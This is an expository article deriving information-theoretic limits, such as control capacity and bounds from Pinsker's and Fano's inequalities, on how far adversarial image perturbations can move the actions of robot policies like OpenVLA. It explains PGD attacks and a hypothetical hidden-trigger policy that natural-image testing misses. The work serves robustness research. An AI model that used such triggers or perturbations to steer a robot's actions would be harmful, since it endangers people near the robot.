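# Mutual information as a bound on adversarial vulnerability: channel-capacity ceilings for neural encoders

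## Encoders, perturbations and the measures of information

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described the alterations as small but deliberately worst-case, and noted that models often give the wrong answer with high confidence. One approach to the problem uses information theory, which Claude Shannon developed in 1948 to study messages sent over noisy lines. It treats a neural network as a communication channel and measures how much information can pass through. If little can pass, an attacker may have limited ability to change the output. That depends on which information passes, and between which two points in the network.

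### From a camera image to a robot's action

A vision-language-action model, such as the openly released OpenVLA-7B, maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. Tai (2026), in *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free*, tested OpenVLA-7B on camera frames of 128 × 128 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 49,152 numbers per frame. The encoder, φ, is the part of the network that turns the image into a vector or a set of vectors. OpenVLA's encoder combines two pretrained vision networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Later layers take these features together with the instruction and produce seven numbers, six for the position and orientation of the robot's hand and one for its gripper. The policy, π, is the complete rule from observation to action.

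The attacker acts before the encoder. To the clean image X the attacker adds a perturbation δ, which gives the attacked image X̃ = X + δ. No pixel value may change by more than the budget ε. Researchers usually write the budget as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255; a budget of 8/255 allows a change of about 3% of the full range. The network itself stays the same, so there are two parallel paths:

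- clean: X → φ(X) → A
- attacked: X̃ = X + δ → φ(X̃) → Ã

Here A is the action the policy produces from the clean image, and Ã is the action it produces from the attacked one. The two can differ severely. Tai cites Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack with a budget of 16/255 cut OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks, from over 95% to under 5%. PGD changes the image step by step along the gradient while staying within the budget.

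Random noise does much less harm than an adversarial perturbation of the same size. If a unit in a network sums all 49,152 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who knows the signs of the weights can push every pixel in the harmful direction and shift the sum by 15.4 at a budget of 8/255. If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel and the typical shift is 0.07. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this linear behaviour is the main cause of adversarial examples. The difference between the two shifts also matters for information theory, because many of its standard formulas describe random noise.

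### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a variable X that takes each value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

When entropy is computed with natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. A robot that chooses among four moves with equal probability has an action entropy of ln 4 = 1.386 nats. If it makes one move 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time, its action entropy falls to 0.168 nats.

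No variable can have more entropy than the logarithm of the number of values it can take. OpenVLA divides each of its seven action coordinates into 256 bins, so its action carries at most 7 × ln 256 = 38.8 nats. This output-alphabet ceiling limits any mutual information that involves the action, however large the image. Actual behaviour uses the bins unevenly, and Tai estimated the entropy of the expert demonstrations at 24.7 to 27.4 nats, depending on the group of tasks.

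Mutual information is the amount by which knowledge of one variable reduces the uncertainty in another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains in X once Y is known. Take a fair bit that passes over a line which flips it one time in ten. This is the binary symmetric channel of the textbooks. The sender's bit has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the flipping leaves 0.325 nats of uncertainty about it, and the received bit therefore carries 0.368 nats. If the line flipped half of all bits, the mutual information would be zero.

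Mutual information is defined as an average, which matters for safety. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, note that observation reduces uncertainty on average, but a single observation can increase it. Suppose that an alarm sounds if either of two fair coins lands heads. The alarm sounds with probability 3/4, so its entropy is 0.562 nats. Seeing that the first coin is tails raises the entropy to 0.693 nats, and seeing heads lowers it to zero. The mutual information between the first coin and the alarm, 0.216 nats, is the average reduction over both cases. Similarly, we can infer little about the worst image from a bound on mutual information taken over many images.

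Mutual information also does not measure correctness, and it can be high even when every prediction is wrong. Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* by attacking small digit classifiers on photographs of house numbers, so that each digit would be classified as the next one (0 as 1, 1 as 2, and so on up to 9 as 0). The information between the true digit and the prediction began at 1.7 to 1.9 nats. As the attack grew stronger, the information first fell, then rose to its maximum of about 2.2 nats while accuracy went to zero. Anyone who knew the pattern could then recover the true digit perfectly from the wrong prediction. Galloway and colleagues argue that at this strength the altered images had become legitimate members of the target class.

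### Channel capacity and the data processing inequality

The mutual information between a channel's input and output depends on how often the sender uses each input. On the line that flips one bit in ten, it is 0.368 nats per use if the sender sends 0 and 1 equally often, but only 0.146 if the sender sends 0 nine times in ten. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information over all allowed input distributions, which for this line is the 0.368 nats from equal use of 0 and 1. Capacity therefore depends on the channel and the limits on the sender, but not on which allowed distribution the sender uses.

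The data processing inequality states that processing cannot add information. If Z depends on X only through Y, so that X → Y → Z is a chain, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

Connecting two of the flipping lines in series raises the probability that a bit arrives wrong to 0.18 and lowers the information from 0.368 to 0.222 nats. No device placed after the first line can restore the information lost in that line.

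Applied to the robot, the inequality works on both paths at once. The clean action is a function of the clean features and the attacked action is a function of the attacked features. It follows that

I(A;Ã) ≤ I(φ(X);φ(X̃)) ≤ I(X;X̃).

The clean and attacked actions can share no more information than the clean and attacked features do, and the features can share no more than the images. A measurement at the encoder therefore gives a limit at least as low as a measurement on pixels, but the inequality doesn't determine how much lower. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that a one-to-one function preserves mutual information exactly, so an encoder that maps different images to different features may lose nothing. Noise inside the channel forces a loss. For a line that flips bits with probability 0.1, a stronger version of the inequality guarantees that at most 64% of the incoming information gets through.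 In the example of the two lines, this limit is 0.236 nats, and the actual value is 0.222.

### The Gaussian channel

Pixels and features take many values, so the usual model for them is a channel that adds Gaussian noise. Let the signal X have variance σ²ₓ, let the noise N have variance σ²ₙ, and let the receiver see Y = X + N. A Gaussian variable with variance v has a differential entropy (the version of entropy for continuous variables) of ½ ln(2πe·v). The information is the entropy of the output minus the entropy of the noise:

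I(X;Y) = ½ ln(2πe(σ²ₓ + σ²ₙ)) − ½ ln(2πe·σ²ₙ) = ½ ln(1 + σ²ₓ/σ²ₙ).

An image has many directions of variation, that is, patterns of pixels that brighten and darken together. Principal component analysis finds a set of directions that are uncorrelated with one another, each with its own variance λᵢ. If the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction, the total is a sum:

I(X;X̃) = Σ ½ ln(1 + λᵢ/σ²).

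In an example with three directions, the signal variances are 99, 3 and 0.1, and the noise variance is 1. Doubling the noise amplitude raises the noise variance to 4.

| Signal variance | Information, noise variance 1 | Information, noise variance 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.303 nats | 1.624 nats |
| 3 | 0.693 nats | 0.280 nats |
| 0.1 | 0.048 nats | 0.012 nats |
| Total | 3.043 nats | 1.916 nats |

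The strongest direction holds 97% of the signal variance but supplies only 76% of the information at the lower noise level, because the logarithm compresses large ratios. For the same reason, many moderately strong directions together supply a lot of information. A thousand directions like the first would give 2,303 nats, about sixty times what OpenVLA's action could carry. Sums over image directions therefore produce very large ceilings, whatever the policy does with the image.

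The formula is exact when the signal and the noise are both Gaussian and the noise is independent of the signal. If the signal is not Gaussian but both conditions on the noise hold, the formula is still an upper limit on the information, because a Gaussian signal carries the most information for a given variance. A signal that takes only the values +1 and −1, for instance, can never carry more than 0.693 nats, however faint the noise. If either condition on the noise fails, the formula may not be an upper limit.

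Non-Gaussian noise has the opposite effect. Polyanskiy and Wu show that when the signal is Gaussian, Gaussian noise lets through the least information of any independent noise with the same variance, so for other independent noise the formula gives a lower limit. For noise spread evenly over an interval, the true value exceeds the formula by up to about 0.18 nats per direction when the signal is strong. The extreme case is noise that always equals +ε or −ε, as when an attack changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. Someone who sees the sum of a continuous signal and this noise can narrow the signal down to two values, so the mutual information is infinite. (Real images have finitely many colour levels, so their mutual information is finite.) Independence is the condition an adversary is least likely to satisfy, since a gradient attack computes δ from the image itself, and without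 independence the formula is no longer a ceiling.

The sum of the information in each direction is an upper limit on the joint information when the noise acts on each direction separately. Otherwise, the sum can be too low, as in an example from Polyanskiy and Wu. The inputs are two independent fair bits; the first output indicates whether they differ, and the second output repeats the first input. Each output carries zero information about the input in the same position, but the two outputs together reveal both inputs, which is 1.386 nats. The sum can also be too high. If ten inputs are copies of one fair bit and all arrive intact, the sum is 6.93 nats but the joint information is 0.693 nats. Neighbouring pixels are close to being copies of each other, so researchers sum over principal components instead of raw pixels.

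### Two channels that share a name

A network under attack contains two channels, which writers on the subject often confuse. The first runs from the clean input to the attacked input, with the clean image as the message and the perturbation as the noise. Its mutual information, I(X;X̃), is called the retained information and measures how much the attacked image still reveals about the clean one. The second runs from the perturbation to the output while the clean input stays fixed at x, so the perturbation is the message. The control capacity, C(x), is this channel's largest mutual information over all distributions of perturbations within the attacker's budget.

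The retained information I(X;X̃) bounds how closely the attacked action can follow the clean action, so limiting it caps robustness in this sense. Limiting the control capacity C(x) instead caps vulnerability, and if C(x) is zero, no permitted perturbation can affect the output at x.

A toy case shows the difference between the two. Suppose an image shows one of four scenes with equal probability, and half of the images have a faint stripe, independently of the scene. Within the budget, an attacker can't alter the scene but can set the stripe, and does so at random. The attacked image then contains full information about the scene and none about the original stripe, so the retained information is ln 4 = 1.386 nats for every network. Three networks differ only in what they output.

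| The network reports | Information shared by clean and attacked outputs | Control capacity |
|---|---|---|
| the scene | 1.386 nats | 0 |
| the stripe | 0 | 0.693 nats |
| both | 1.386 nats | 0.693 nats |

The network that outputs both retains as much information as the data processing inequality permits, yet the attacker still completely controls part of its output. High retained information therefore gives no protection against control. Low retained information doesn't establish vulnerability, either. A policy that always performs the same action has a constant output, which shares zero information with anything, and no attack can change it. Measured by mutual information, such a policy has no robustness, though it is perfectly stable in the everyday sense.

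The attacker's budget also affects the two quantities differently. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so control capacity can only stay the same or rise, while retained information normally falls. In the Gaussian example above, doubling the perturbation's amplitude reduced retained information from 3.04 to 1.92 nats. Suppose instead that the image is fixed and the network adds internal Gaussian noise of variance 1 in each of the three directions. If the perturbation's size is limited to 1 in each direction, control capacity is at most 3 × ½ ln 2 = 1.04 nats; if the limit is 2, it is at most 3 × ½ ln 5 = 2.41 nats. The perturbation's variance is in the numerator of the signal-to-noise ratio for control capacity, but in the denominator for retained information. Most deployed networks have no internal noise, and for them C(x) is the logarithm of the number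 of different outputs that the attacker can reach from x.

The definition must fix the clean input, because an estimate that pools many images can miss an attacker who has complete control over each of them. Suppose the image is a fair bit, the perturbation either flips it or leaves it alone, and the network reports the result. Across all images, the output is independent of the perturbation, so their mutual information is zero. Given the image, the output reveals exactly what the attacker did, which is 0.693 nats of control. Polyanskiy and Wu use the same arithmetic to show that conditioning on a third variable can raise mutual information from zero to its maximum.

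Tai calls I(X;X̃) the "adversarial channel capacity" and uses it as an upper bound on the sum of a policy's capability and robustness. It measures how much information about the input survives the attack, and Tai notes that it shrinks as the attack budget grows. The name can be confusing because it suggests the attacker's capacity to do harm.

### Where the idea came from

Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced the information bottleneck in 1999. The method rewards a representation for keeping information that helps predict a target and penalises it for keeping any other information about the input. Tai traces the study of neural networks through mutual information to Tishby and Zaslavsky, who applied the bottleneck to deep learning in 2015. If a network can do its task with less information about its input, the surplus may be what attackers exploit.

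Galloway, Taylor and Moussa made a similar argument in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018). They blamed adversarial examples on the growth of model capacity without regularisation (penalties that keep a model simple) while common datasets stayed about as large and varied as before. By "capacity" they meant the range of functions that a model can fit, which is neither of the two channel quantities above. The house-number experiment later that year fits their view, though it compared only two small networks. Under the attack that shifted each digit by one, the network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lost about 0.35 nats at its lowest point, and the network without it lost about 0.52.

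Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2018), in *One Bit Matters*, located the surplus in the features. Their example is a tiny network that decides whether two bits are equal and also receives a third, irrelevant bit. They tried all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 for the two weights attached to the irrelevant bit. With both weights at zero, the network made no errors on the eight possible inputs; every other setting gave four or six. They also proved that if a network's features keep all the information about the label and adversarial examples exist, those features are not the most compact ones that would keep it. Redundancy is therefore necessary for adversarial examples but not sufficient, and the theorem does not quantify how much redundancy is dangerous. Their measurements are weaker support. Attacked images of handwritten digits compressed to 504 bytes on average, against 431 for clean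 ones, but adding almost any fine noise to a clean digit would make it harder to compress.

Others started from Shannon's model and reached the opposite conclusion. *An Information-Theoretic Explanation for the Adversarial Fragility of AI Classifiers* (2019) emphasizes how sharply a classifier reduces its input, for example from 784 pixels to ten scores for handwritten digits. *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning* (2020) defends the feature compression hypothesis, which holds that networks are fragile because they keep only the few features that suffice when nobody is attacking. On this view, redundancy protects a classifier much as repetition protects a message sent over a noisy channel.

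The two diagnoses conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different channels. Discarding features can remove some that the attacker would have exploited, which lowers control capacity. It can also remove evidence that would have survived the attack, which lowers the information shared by the clean and attacked features. Which effect is larger depends on the features the network drops and cannot be determined from the total amount of information it carries.

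## How the capacity of the perturbation's channel limits movement of the output

Fix a clean image x and let the attacker add any perturbation δ within the budget. Each choice of δ gives the network's output a probability distribution, Pδ. Leaving the image alone is one of the choices, so the clean distribution P₀ belongs to the same family. The control capacity C(x) is the most that the output can reveal about which δ the attacker chose. If it can reveal only a little, the distributions must be close to one another, and the distance between the clean and attacked outputs has a limit:

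TV(P₀, Pδ) ≤ √(2C(x)) for every permitted δ.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose a robot drops a cup 1% of the time when its camera image is clean. If TV is at most 0.2, no permitted perturbation can make it drop the cup more than 21% of the time. This limit on vulnerability applies to each perturbation separately, including one that a gradient attack computes from the image.

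### The radius of the reachable outputs

The proof starts from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution P is from a reference distribution Q:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y)).

The divergence D(P‖Q) is zero when P and Q are identical, and infinite when an output has positive probability under P but zero probability under Q. Unlike an ordinary distance, it need not equal D(Q‖P), and D(P‖R) can be larger than D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R).

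The redundancy-capacity theorem states that control capacity is a radius in this measure:

C(x) = min over Q of max over δ of D(Pδ‖Q).

The reference Q can be any distribution over outputs, even one that no perturbation produces. The best Q is the centre of the family, and the radius C(x) is the divergence from that centre to the farthest reachable distribution. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) credits the theorem to Gallager and Ryabko. The theorem's name comes from data compression, where an engineer must choose one code before knowing which of several sources will produce the data. The divergence is the extra length that the code adds for a given source, and the radius is the smallest achievable worst-case extra length. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) uses the same quantity to measure how rich a statistical model is, since a more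 varied family of distributions tends to have a larger radius.

In a small example using the channel that flips one bit in ten, the attacker has two options, and the output is 0 with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. With the centre at (0.5, 0.5), each output distribution has a divergence from the centre of 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.368 nats, which is the channel's capacity. Moving the centre to (0.6, 0.4) lowers the first distribution's divergence to 0.226 nats but raises the second's to 0.551.

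The bound needs only one half of the theorem, namely that no reachable distribution has a divergence from the centre greater than C(x). Polyanskiy and Wu prove it as follows:

1. Take the random mix of perturbations that attains the capacity, and replace a small share λ of it with one particular δ. Call the average output of the new mix Q′.
2. The information carried by the new mix is λ·D(Pδ‖Q′) plus (1 − λ) times the old mix's average divergence from Q′.
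3. The old mix's average divergence is at least C(x), because a mix has its smallest average divergence when the reference is its own average output.
4. The new mix cannot carry more than C(x), which is the maximum. So D(Pδ‖Q′) is at most C(x).
5. As λ shrinks to zero, Q′ approaches the average output of the original mix, which is the centre.

If some perturbation lay farther out, a sender could transmit more information by using it more often. This is why capacity constrains each individual perturbation, even though it is defined through random ones. Polyanskiy and Wu also cover channels with finite capacity on which no mix of perturbations attains the maximum.

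The next step converts divergence into total variation distance, which can be added along a route. Pinsker's inequality does this:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √(D(P‖Q)/2).

Every reachable distribution, including the clean one, is therefore within √(C(x)/2) of the centre. By the triangle inequality, the clean and attacked distributions are at most 2√(C(x)/2) = √(2C(x)) apart. The constant depends on conventions. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, for example, defines total variation on a scale from 0 to 2, which doubles the bound.

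### How tight the limit is

When C(x) = 0.02 nats, the limit on the total variation distance is √0.04 = 0.2. At 0.5 nats the limit reaches 1, the largest value that distance can take, so at this capacity or above it no longer restricts how far the output can move.

A sharper limit follows from a result about guessing. Suppose that the attacker tosses a fair coin and either applies δ or leaves the image alone. An observer sees the output and guesses which. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the best guesser's error probabilities in the two cases sum to 1 − TV, so the guess is wrong with probability (1 − TV)/2. A guess with error probability e leaves at most h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e) nats of uncertainty about the coin. The output must then have carried at least ln 2 − h(e) nats, and it cannot have carried more than C(x):

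ln 2 − h((1 − TV)/2) ≤ C(x).

This version stays informative until C(x) reaches ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The values below are worked calculations from the two formulas.

| Control capacity (nats) | Largest TV, simple limit | Largest TV, sharper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.200 | 0.199 |
| 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| 0.3 | 0.775 | 0.733 |
| 0.5 | 1 (empty) | 0.904 |
| 0.6 | 1 (empty) | 0.962 |
| 0.693 | 1 (empty) | 1 (empty) |

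The channel that flips one bit in ten has a capacity of 0.368 nats, and its two output distributions are 0.8 apart. The sharper formula gives a limit of exactly 0.8, while the simple one gives 0.858. Channels with other flipping rates also reach the sharper limit, at every capacity up to ln 2, so no formula that uses only C(x) can give a tighter limit.

For other channels, the limit can be far above the true distance. Suppose a hypothetical policy uses OpenVLA's action format, which has seven coordinates of 256 bins each. It performs a default action 99% of the time and whatever action the perturbation specifies the other 1%. The attacker can choose among about 7 × 10¹⁶ actions, so the channel still carries 0.01 × 38.8 = 0.388 nats. The sharper limit then allows a distance of 0.82, but the true distance is 0.01. The gap arises because capacity depends on how many different actions the attacker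 can cause as well as how often, while total variation depends only on how often. A small control capacity therefore guarantees stability, but a large one does not establish that an attack succeeds.

### From distributions to actions

Robot engineers often care more about the average action than about the probability of an event. If an action coordinate always lies in an interval of width R, its mean can shift by at most R × TV, which is at most R√(2C(x)). Suppose a robot's hand can move up to 5 cm left or right in one step, so R is 10 cm. With C(x) = 0.02 nats, an attack can shift the average movement by at most 2 cm.

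That average could come from something worse than a steady 2 cm drift. The largest permitted shift occurs when 20% of the probability jumps from one end of the range to the other. The hand would then go 5 cm the wrong way in one step out of five, and a single such step might knock something over. A limit on the mean is therefore much more useful when errors average out, as when a robot corrects its position continuously, than when one bad action is irreversible.

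Repetition also weakens the guarantee. Polyanskiy and Wu show that capacity adds up over independent uses of a channel. If an attacker perturbs 25 fixed images in turn and the network draws fresh noise for each, 0.02 nats per step adds up to 0.5 nats, and the simple limit on the whole sequence of actions no longer rules anything out. A robot that acts several times a second takes 25 steps within seconds. This calculation leaves out the effect of each action on the next image in real operation.

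### Deterministic policies

Most deployed networks have no internal noise, so each Pδ is a single output with probability 1. Once δ is known, no uncertainty remains about the output, so the information between them is simply the entropy of the output. The attacker maximises it by picking one perturbation for each reachable output and using them equally often. With n reachable outputs,

C(x) = ln n.

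For a deterministic policy, if n is 1, the capacity is zero and the policy is constant throughout the budget. If n is 2, the capacity is already ln 2 (0.693 nats), where both versions of the bound are vacuous. The capacity cannot lie between these two values, so the bound can confirm that nothing changes, but it can never establish a partial limit such as "at most 20%".

Part of the problem is the measure of distance. *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2019) notes that the total variation between deterministic outputs is 0 if they agree and 1 if they differ. A perturbation that moves one coordinate of the robot's action by one bin out of 256 therefore counts as much as one that reverses the whole movement. Control capacity also ignores the size of the movement. A policy whose output can only switch between two neighbouring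 bins has the same capacity as one whose output can only switch between "stop" and "full speed".

A deterministic encoder with real-valued features usually produces slightly different features for every perturbation, so for the encoder's own output, n is as large as the number of perturbations. That number is finite on a computer. At a budget of 8/255, each stored colour value can take at most 17 values, so a frame of 49,152 colour values allows up to 49,152 × ln 17, or about 139,000 nats. This figure reflects the pixel format and gives almost no information about how far the features move.

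### The output-alphabet ceiling

The output-alphabet ceiling, ln N for an output with N possible values, also applies to control capacity. The radius gives a short proof. No distribution over N outputs has a divergence greater than ln N from the uniform distribution, so a centre placed there gives a radius of at most ln N, and the best centre can't give a larger one. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* proves the ceiling this way for a family of divergences.

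OpenVLA's ceiling of 38.8 nats applies to every image, attack budget and setting of the network's weights, and it can be known without running the network. The attacker has 139,000 nats of choice, but at most 38.8 can pass through the policy to affect a single action. A ceiling measured at the encoder is therefore informative about the action only if it is below 38.8 nats.

The ceiling can't limit how far the output moves, though. The smallest alphabet that permits any choice has two outputs and a ceiling of ln 2, at which the bound on total variation is already vacuous. A coarser action format still has some value because it reduces how many different actions an attacker can select. The attacker needs a control capacity of at least ln M to reliably pick any one of M actions. A capacity of 3 nats would rule out reliable choice among more than 20 actions, but those 20 could still include the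 most dangerous action the robot can perform.

The lower entropy that Tai estimated for expert demonstrations cannot replace 38.8 nats as the ceiling on an attacker's control, because the attacker can push the policy into actions that no demonstration contains.

### What randomness in the encoder adds

Noise inside the encoder makes the output distributions overlap, and control capacity can then take values between zero and ln 2. Suppose that the encoder adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to its features, and that no permitted perturbation can move the noiseless features by more than a distance Δ. Two Gaussian distributions with the same spread and centres Δ apart have a divergence of Δ²/(2σ²). If the reference Q is the clean distribution, every attacked distribution lies within that divergence of it. Any reference gives an upper limit on the radius, so

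C(x) ≤ Δ²/(2σ²).

With noise five times as large as the greatest shift, C(x) is at most 0.02 nats and the output distribution moves by at most 0.2. By the data processing inequality, the same limit holds for the action, whatever the later layers do with the noisy features. The true movement is 0.080, according to a formula for Gaussian noise in Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*. When the noise distribution is known, calculating the distance directly therefore gives a tighter limit than going through capacity.

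The noise that protects against attacks also blurs real differences between scenes. For the policy to tell two equally likely scenes apart with an error rate of 2.3%, the encoder must place their features 4σ apart. In this example that is 20Δ, or twenty times the distance an attack can cover.

Δ must also be the worst-case shift. For instance, the unit that sums all the pixel values shifts by 15.4 under the best attack but typically by only 0.07 under random signs. Setting the noise to five times the worst-case shift gives a standard deviation of 77. An engineer who used the random shift instead would choose 0.35, and the best attack could then shift the output by 44 times the size of the noise, which is practically full control.

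The same caution applies to estimates of C(x). Any particular mix of perturbations yields a mutual information that is at most the capacity, so a search over attacks gives only a lower bound on C(x). Substituting that lower bound into √(2C) does not give a guaranteed limit on the output's movement. Polyanskiy and Wu describe the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, an iterative method that gives lower and upper bounds on the capacity at every step. The upper bound is the largest divergence of any Pδ from the current average output. Finding it requires checking every permitted perturbation, which is easy for a channel with a dozen inputs but impossible for an image. This search is unnecessary when there is a proven limit on how far the features can move, as in the Gaussian calculation.

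Finally, the noise must be unpredictable. If the network reuses a fixed list of random numbers and the attacker knows the list, the network is deterministic to the attacker, and the channel's capacity is again either zero or at least ln 2. A policy has some useful randomness at its output if it samples each action from the probabilities it computes, but not if it always takes the most probable action.

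### Why an average over natural inputs gives no guarantee

Researchers usually estimate the mutual information between inputs and actions, I(X;A), over naturally occurring images. A low value does not imply that the input, or an attacker who changes it, has little influence on the action. A simple policy is a counterexample.

Let the policy always output "stop", except on a trigger set of images where it outputs "go". Natural images fall in the trigger set with probability one in a million. The policy is deterministic, so I(X;A) is the entropy of the action:

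I(X;A) = h(0.000001) ≈ 0.000015 nats.

An attacker who can reach the trigger set from x can choose between "stop" and "go" at will. The control capacity there is 0.693 nats, and the distance between clean and attacked outputs is 1. The measured information, 0.000015 nats, is about 47,000 times smaller than the control capacity. Putting it into the formula for control capacity would wrongly limit the output's movement to √(2 × 0.000015), or about 0.005.

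A set of inputs can be rare among natural images but easy for an attacker to reach. Suppose that the policy outputs "go" when twenty particular colour values in the image are all odd numbers. If odd and even values are equally likely and independent, a natural image meets this condition with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million. An attacker with a budget of 1/255 can make any image meet it by adding 1 to each of the twenty values that is even. Ordinary testing would probably miss the trigger, because a random sample of 100,000 natural images has about a nine in ten chance of containing no image that meets the condition.

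Mutual information barely reflects the trigger's effect because it weights each input by its natural frequency. On a trigger image, the action's divergence from the policy's average behaviour is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8 nats, but these images have a frequency of one in a million, so they add only about 0.000014 nats to the mutual information. An attacker can choose how often the trigger appears, and control capacity accounts for this by maximising over every distribution of permitted perturbations.

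The ordinary mutual information between inputs and actions gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on control capacity. An attacker can have complete control over a network even when this average is low. The average can also be high when the attacker has no control. In the stripe example, the network whose output depends only on the scene has 1.386 nats of information about its natural inputs, but an attacker who can change only the stripe has no influence over it.

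Cryptographers met the same problem with the wiretap channel, on which a sender transmits a message while an eavesdropper listens over a noisier line. *A Cryptographic Treatment of the Wiretap Channel* (2012) criticises the usual security measure, the information the eavesdropper gets about a uniformly random message. Real messages aren't uniformly random, so a low value doesn't ensure their security. The paper instead uses the maximum over all message distributions, and points out that Shannon's definition of perfect privacy didn't depend on the distribution either. The square-root bound works with this maximum, and *Secret Communication over Broadcast Erasure Channels with State-feedback* (2014) uses it to limit how well an eavesdropper can tell any two chosen messages apart. In an attacked network the opponent writes the message, so low capacity keeps the message from having an effect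 rather than keeping it secret.

Averaging over natural images is valid if the maximum is taken first, by computing C(x) for each image over all permitted perturbations. Because the square root is concave, the average worst-case movement is then at most the square root of twice the average capacity. Individual images can still be fully vulnerable. If one image in a hundred has a capacity of ln 2 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.007 nats and the limit on average movement is 0.12. But the average now reflects the hidden trigger, because for the policy that checks twenty colour values, C(x) is 0.693 nats at every image and the average is therefore the same.

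## Theorems that tie dependence on the input to vulnerability

The square-root bound requires the control capacity, which is impractical to compute for an image encoder. Other theorems use quantities that researchers can estimate from a sample of images, such as the mutual information between an encoder's input and its features. Some of these theorems prove that a network must be vulnerable, while others prove that it can't be very vulnerable. The training methods built on them also differ in whether they aim to make an encoder keep more information or less.

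### Information that an attack can remove from the features

Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, ask how much information an attacker can remove from an encoder's features. An attacker who moves every image by no more than the budget turns the clean images X into attacked images X′. The representation vulnerability is the largest loss of information that this can cause:

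RV = max over X′ of [I(X;φ(X)) − I(X′;φ(X′))].

Subtracting RV from the clean information leaves the worst-case information, I_min, which is the smallest value that I(X′;φ(X′)) can take. The theorem assumes K equally common classes and covers every classifier that reads the features:

accuracy under attack ≤ (I_min + ln 2) / ln K.

The proof treats the true label, the clean image, the attacked image, the features and the predicted label as a chain. By the data processing inequality, the prediction can't carry more information about the true label than the features carry about the attacked image. Given this bound, Fano's inequality limits how often the prediction can be right.

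This is a lower bound on vulnerability. If I_min is small, no later layer can make the classifier robust, but a large I_min does not guarantee robustness. In the attack on house numbers, accuracy was zero at about 2.2 nats, where the formula gives an accuracy ceiling above 100%.

For one simple case Zhu and colleagues prove limits in both directions. The two classes are Gaussian clouds on opposite sides of the origin, and the encoder reports only on which side of a plane an image lies. Let G be the adversarial gap, the increase in the best classifier's error rate under attack. With h the entropy of a two-way choice, as before,

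ln 2 − h(½ − G/2) ≤ RV ≤ ln 2 − h(½ − G).

(The published theorem reverses these two limits, which would make the lower one exceed the upper. The order here follows from the probabilities in its proof.) If representation vulnerability (RV) is 0.02 nats, the gap is at most 0.2. In this case low RV guarantees robustness, but there is no such proof for real images.

The main test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and took the features from the layer of ten class scores. For ordinary networks, the estimated worst-case information and the accuracy under PGD were both close to zero, while the formula's ceiling on accuracy was about 30%. For networks trained on attacked images, the ceiling was about 75% and the measured accuracy was about 50%. The highest estimate of worst-case information was 1.08 nats, which gives a ceiling of 77.0%.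 Zhu and colleagues call the bound reasonably tight.

Part of the slack comes from a simplification. With zero information a classifier can only guess, and it will be right 10% of the time, but the term ln 2 allows 30%. Fano's inequality in its full form is

ln K − h(e) − e ln(K − 1) ≤ I,

where e is the error rate. It gives the correct 10% at zero information, and at 1.08 nats it lowers the ceiling from 77.0% to 71.5%.

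The information estimates are a bigger problem. They come from a second neural network, trained to tell an image paired with its own features from an image paired with another image's features. This method approaches the true information from below, so its estimates can be too low, which makes the accuracy ceiling too low. The paper's own figures show that this happened. For ordinary networks on clean images, the estimates reached at most 1.25 nats, but one such network classified 86.3% of clean test images correctly, which requires at least 1.60 nats by the full form of Fano's inequality. The search for the worst attack has the opposite error, because a weaker attack leaves more information and so makes the ceiling too high. The 77% ceiling is therefore an estimate that the theorem does not guarantee.

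If mutual information were computed exactly, the ceiling would usually disappear. The information between an image and the output of a deterministic encoder equals the entropy of that output. If 10,000 equally likely images all have different features, this is ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats, four times what a ten-class label can hold. If the attacked images also have different features, the attack removes no information and RV is zero, however many predictions change. The theorem is valid, but it is informative only when the encoder has few distinct outputs or adds noise.

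The theorem leads to a training method that maximises the worst-case information, so the encoder learns to keep more information about its input. Zhu and colleagues trained encoders this way without labels, then fitted classifiers to the features.

| Encoder | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximises clean information | ordinary | 58.8% | 0.2% |
| maximises clean information | trained on attacked images | 29.8% | 15.1% |
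| maximises worst-case information | ordinary | 62.5% | 14.1% |
| maximises worst-case information | trained on attacked images | 52.3% | 31.5% |
| trained with labels on attacked images | trained jointly | 70.7% | 40.5% |

The new objective helped with both kinds of classifier, and with an ordinary classifier it also raised clean accuracy. The estimates seem to be a useful training signal even though they are unreliable measurements.

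### A kernel measure in place of mutual information

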